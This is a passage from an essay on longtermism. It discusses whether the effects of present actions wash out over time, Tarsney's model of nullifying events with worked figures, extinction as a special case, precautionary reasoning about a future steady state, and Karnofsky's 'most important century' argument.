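Baumann also doubted that advanced AI was "around the corner". A commenter on *How can we influence the long-term future?* replied that the article Baumann linked to argued only against AI arriving within ten years, and that AI in 30 or 40 years would still be very close by historical standards. Baumann accepted this and added that 30 to 40 years away might even be the best time to have an influence, depending on how quickly people's influence falls with distance in time and how quickly the probability of AI rises, but he thought this very unclear.

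In August 2025, MacAskill quoted odds of 77% for AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100 from the forecasting site Metaculus. These forecasts weaken one of Baumann's reasons but don't refute his estimate. A period of 1,000 years leaves more than nine centuries after either date, so the estimate depends mainly on what happens once AGI exists. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving in that period, and a steady state is practically impossible without it. The probability of a steady state is then above 50% only if AGI has more than about a 56% chance of leading to one in the time that remains. The Metaculus forecasts don't cover that chance. Someone who agrees with Tomasik that AGI could speed up value drift might expect early AGI and still agree with Baumann.

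### Do the effects of present actions wash out?

If a steady state is far away or never comes, later events may cancel the effects of what people do now. Writers on the long-term future call this washing out. Baumann describes it as a "frustrating conclusion", because future people's values would change in many ways before history reached a steady state.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney shows how to calculate how much this matters. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there, when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one, and asks how likely some later event is to make the attempt irrelevant.

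Suppose that a research programme saves humanity from a plague in the year 2500. A war that killed everyone in 9000 would cancel the benefit from then on. So would an alien civilisation that arrived in 9000 and would have settled an empty Earth, if what mattered was having some civilisation here. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "nullifying". If they occur at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is

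e^(−rt)

If an effect has a 0.1% chance of being cancelled each year, the chance that it lasts 10,000 years is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. An effect that would otherwise be worth 100 units at that date therefore has an expected value of 0.005 units. Tarsney starts counting 1,000 years from now, which he treats as the boundary between the near and the far future.

| Yearly chance of cancellation | Left after 1,000 years | Left after 10,000 years | Left after 1 million years |
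|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically nothing |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | Practically nothing |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

If people's choices now influenced which steady state the world reached, the rate would be close to zero from then on. (Tarsney also has a "steady state model", but he uses the term for a civilisation that stays on Earth and stops growing, whatever happens to its values.)

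Nobody knows the true rate, and this uncertainty makes distant effects more important than the average rate would suggest. Suppose the yearly chance that an effect ends is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.0001%. The expected share left after 10,000 years is about 50%, which is the average of what remains in each case. Using the average rate of about 0.05% would wrongly give 0.7%. Even if the lower rate has only a 1% chance of being right, about 1% of the effect is expected to remain, more than 200 times as much as if the higher rate were certain. So even a small chance of a very stable future can account for nearly all of an action's expected long-run effect.

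Tarsney applies the model to a philanthropist with $1 million, who can spend it either on public health in poor countries or on reducing the risk of human extinction. He estimates that spending it on public health would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. For extinction risk, he assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. The philanthropist's share of that effort would raise the chance by about two in 100 trillion. He thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low, and chose it to put longtermism at a disadvantage.

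The result depends heavily on whether people leave Earth:

- If civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing extinction risk does more good as long as the yearly chance of cancellation is below about 0.0135%.
- If civilisation stays on Earth, the chance has to be below about one in 80 million.
- If civilisation stays in the solar system but becomes 100 times as valuable, and the $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, a yearly chance of up to 0.6% is low enough.

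The last two cases allow rates that differ by a factor of about 500,000, so we cannot conclude from the model alone that long-term effects should come first. Tarsney thinks the model gives some reason to focus on thousands or millions of years instead of billions or trillions. For example, if the yearly chance of cancellation is one in 100,000, nearly all the expected benefit in his space-settlement model comes within the next one or two million years.

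### Is extinction a special case?

Many people who expect other effects to fade over time make an exception for extinction. Tarsney partly agrees. He suggests that the effects of reforming values or institutions may be cancelled at a higher rate than those of extinction, because later people could undo the reforms or could have made them anyway.

MacAskill disagrees that extinction is so special, arguing that AGI-enforced institutions and permanent borders in space could also make values and shares of power last. His estimates, described earlier, also imply that if humans went extinct but most other mammals survived, there would be at most about a 25% chance that no other species or aliens would take humanity's place in this part of the cosmos. So for someone who considers the replacements as good as humans, preventing extinction is about 75% less valuable than it first appears.

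He adds that preventing an AI takeover doesn't fit the exception, since the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long-run future must believe that one kind of civilisation is predictably better than another. They can't then consistently reject every other attempt to improve civilisation on the grounds that such differences are unpredictable.

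*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which the persistence of institutions changes what people should do. The world's governments can form a strong world government, which would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also be more authoritarian, and would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If surviving without this government is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it, so the governments should not form it.

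This conclusion depends on the harm lasting. If the authoritarian controls affected only a tenth of the future's value before someone removed them, the loss would be 0.5 instead of 5, and the world government would be the better choice. The loss is smaller than the gain whenever the controls affect less than a fifth of the future's value. People who expect institutions to keep changing should therefore be more willing to accept a flawed emergency government than people who expect the first one to be permanent.

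If lock-in is likely, people can try to delay it or to improve what becomes locked in. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, for example, that major treaties could expire unless governments renewed them, or that countries could temporarily ban claims to resources in space. To improve the result, people could spread power over AGI among several countries and companies, and encourage moral debate before anyone makes irreversible decisions. Delay is only useful if people use the extra time well and a less cautious group doesn't act first.

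### Lasting influence without a steady state

Present actions can have lasting effects even without a steady state. In the model of power, cooperation and technology described earlier, Baumann considers a world that never approaches an attractor. The effect of a small change today might then shrink over time, stay the same size, or grow.

The difference shrinks if later events tend to push the world back to where it would have been. Suppose a country abolishes a cruel punishment earlier than its neighbours, and the gap between them shrinks by 10% each century. About 35% of the gap remains after 1,000 years, and about 0.003% after 10,000.

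Tarsney mentions a case in which the expected difference stays the same. Suppose the quality of a society's values moves one step up or down at random in each period. If someone raises it from 2 to 3, its expected position is one step higher at every later time, even though it never settles. After 10,000 periods, chance will typically have moved it about 100 steps up or down, so no historian could detect the improvement.

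In the third case, small differences in history grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. If a difference doubled every century, a change of one part in a billion could grow to the size of the whole in about 3,000 years. Someone who missed a train could then determine which empires existed in the year 5000. Nobody could use this influence, because missing the train would be as likely to prevent a terrible empire as to cause one.

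An action can have lasting effects that nobody can predict. Tarsney imagines a person with ordinary human abilities who knows the exact probability of every consequence of every action. This person could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a good path, with enough scientific discoveries and correct predictions to persuade the world's leaders to follow it. People today could physically type the same book, but they don't know what to write.

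Predictability is not enough either. Tarsney points out that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, he could be fairly confident it would still be there in a million years. The effect would be lasting and predictable, but useless. Knowing the future also doesn't guarantee the power to change it. Baumann says that an altruist in 1700 who knew the Industrial Revolution was coming would still have struggled to find a way to change its outcome.

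Baumann accepts that people could permanently alter the course of history without a steady state, but thinks it would be very hard to do so predictably. A steady state would help because a person would only have to foresee an action's effects until the world settled, rather than over billions of years of further change. Influence could still be hard, though, because if the world settled gradually, there might never be a moment when a small effort made an unusually large difference.

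### Acting as if a steady state will come

Baumann nevertheless thinks there are precautionary reasons to assume that the world will reach a steady state other than extinction, and that its technology will be close to the most advanced possible. He uses "precautionary reasoning" to mean giving extra weight to hypotheses under which people can have more impact.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would do 1,000 units of good if a steady state were coming and 1 unit if history were going to drift forever. Even if a steady state had only a 5% chance, it would account for 50 of the project's roughly 51 units of expected good. Someone choosing between projects could therefore almost ignore the possibility of endless drift. Baumann assumes advanced technology for a similar reason, since it would let whoever had power do far more good or harm.

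But it isn't enough for a steady state to come eventually. People alive now must also be able to influence it. Baumann suggests three ways this could be true:

- The steady state might be very close after all.
- New technology might speed up change so much that the equivalent of thousands of years of history takes place within a much shorter time.
- Some changes in values might last long enough to affect a distant steady state, in which case spreading better values now would be worthwhile.

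The commenter on his essay questioned the second suggestion, arguing that if events moved far faster than people could follow, the most likely explanation would be that people had already lost most of their power. The commenter also said it was not obvious that setting up a fast digital society well would be easier than making sure our own society goes well for the next 1,000 years. Baumann replied that people might stay in charge by using AI as a tool, or that the starting conditions of a digital society might be unusually easy to shape, but he said he didn't know how strong these replies were.

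This reasoning resembles Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Many people suspect that such arguments are flawed, since they seem to let anyone win a debate by promising a large enough reward. Baumann recognises the resemblance and thinks people should not rely too much on such arguments, but he considers his own acceptable because the possibilities are not too far-fetched. In *Thoughts on longtermism*, he calls a steady state "at least plausible" and thinks this is enough to give people significant expected influence over the long-term future.

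This is a good reply to the objection that a steady state is too unlikely to consider. A probability of 5% or 40% is far larger than the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspicious, and people routinely insure their houses against much less likely events. It is a weaker reply to the objection that no individual is likely to affect the result. Tarsney's deliberately low estimate is that the philanthropist's $1 million has about two chances in 100 trillion of making any difference to humanity's survival, and even a much more optimistic figure he mentions is only one in ten million.

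Tarsney considers someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance to a future in which civilisation spreads through space and the yearly chance of cancellation is one in a million or less. On his other assumptions, this alone makes spending on extinction risk at least 47 times as valuable as spending on public health. But most of that advantage might come from a combination of events with a probability of one in 10¹⁸ or less. More optimistic but still reasonable assumptions could raise this probability to one in 100 million or more. By Tarsney's preferred theory of when people may ignore tiny probabilities, the choice between the two kinds of spending is a borderline case.

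Precautionary reasoning can justify preparing for a steady state, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. It could also be dangerous if several groups adopted it at once. Each would act as if history were about to end, and so would have a strong reason to seize power before its rivals did. Baumann's own advice makes such a power struggle less likely. He wants people to respect other value systems and to follow firm rules, such as never using or advocating violence, partly because polarisation and conflict could make the future much worse.

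### What is left without lock-in?

Karnofsky thinks this would be the "most important century" for humanity in one sense even if lock-in were impossible and billions of years of unpredictable developments followed. He still assumes that AI will probably automate science and technology this century, and that humans as we know them will then stop being the main force in world events. In his view, this century would therefore be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

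He says most of the spirit of his argument survives, since he mainly wants to draw attention to a neglected problem. That seems right for people who care about how the transition affects those who live through it and their descendants over the next few centuries. It is less convincing for people who care about this century mainly because of its effects over billions of years. Without lock-in, they would need another reason to think those effects would last and be predictable.

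Karnofsky also argues that this century could be decisive even if history never settles. He describes three kinds of long-run future. In the first, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the second, military competition continues but has predictable results, because the most productive and aggressive beings take over most of the galaxy. In the third, which he calls "true dynamism", the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people acted to prevent the other two.

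Suppose all three are equally likely today, and this century determines which one happens. If the result is true dynamism, Karnofsky thinks establishing it would still be the most important development of all time, because everything interesting that happened later would depend on it. But this is true only if the openness lasts. A world that escaped lock-in this century could fall into it in the next one, or ten thousand years later, and the century when that happened would be just as decisive as this one. For this century to determine the outcome permanently, people would have to protect the openness so well that nobody could ever end it, and that protection would itself be a kind of lock-in.
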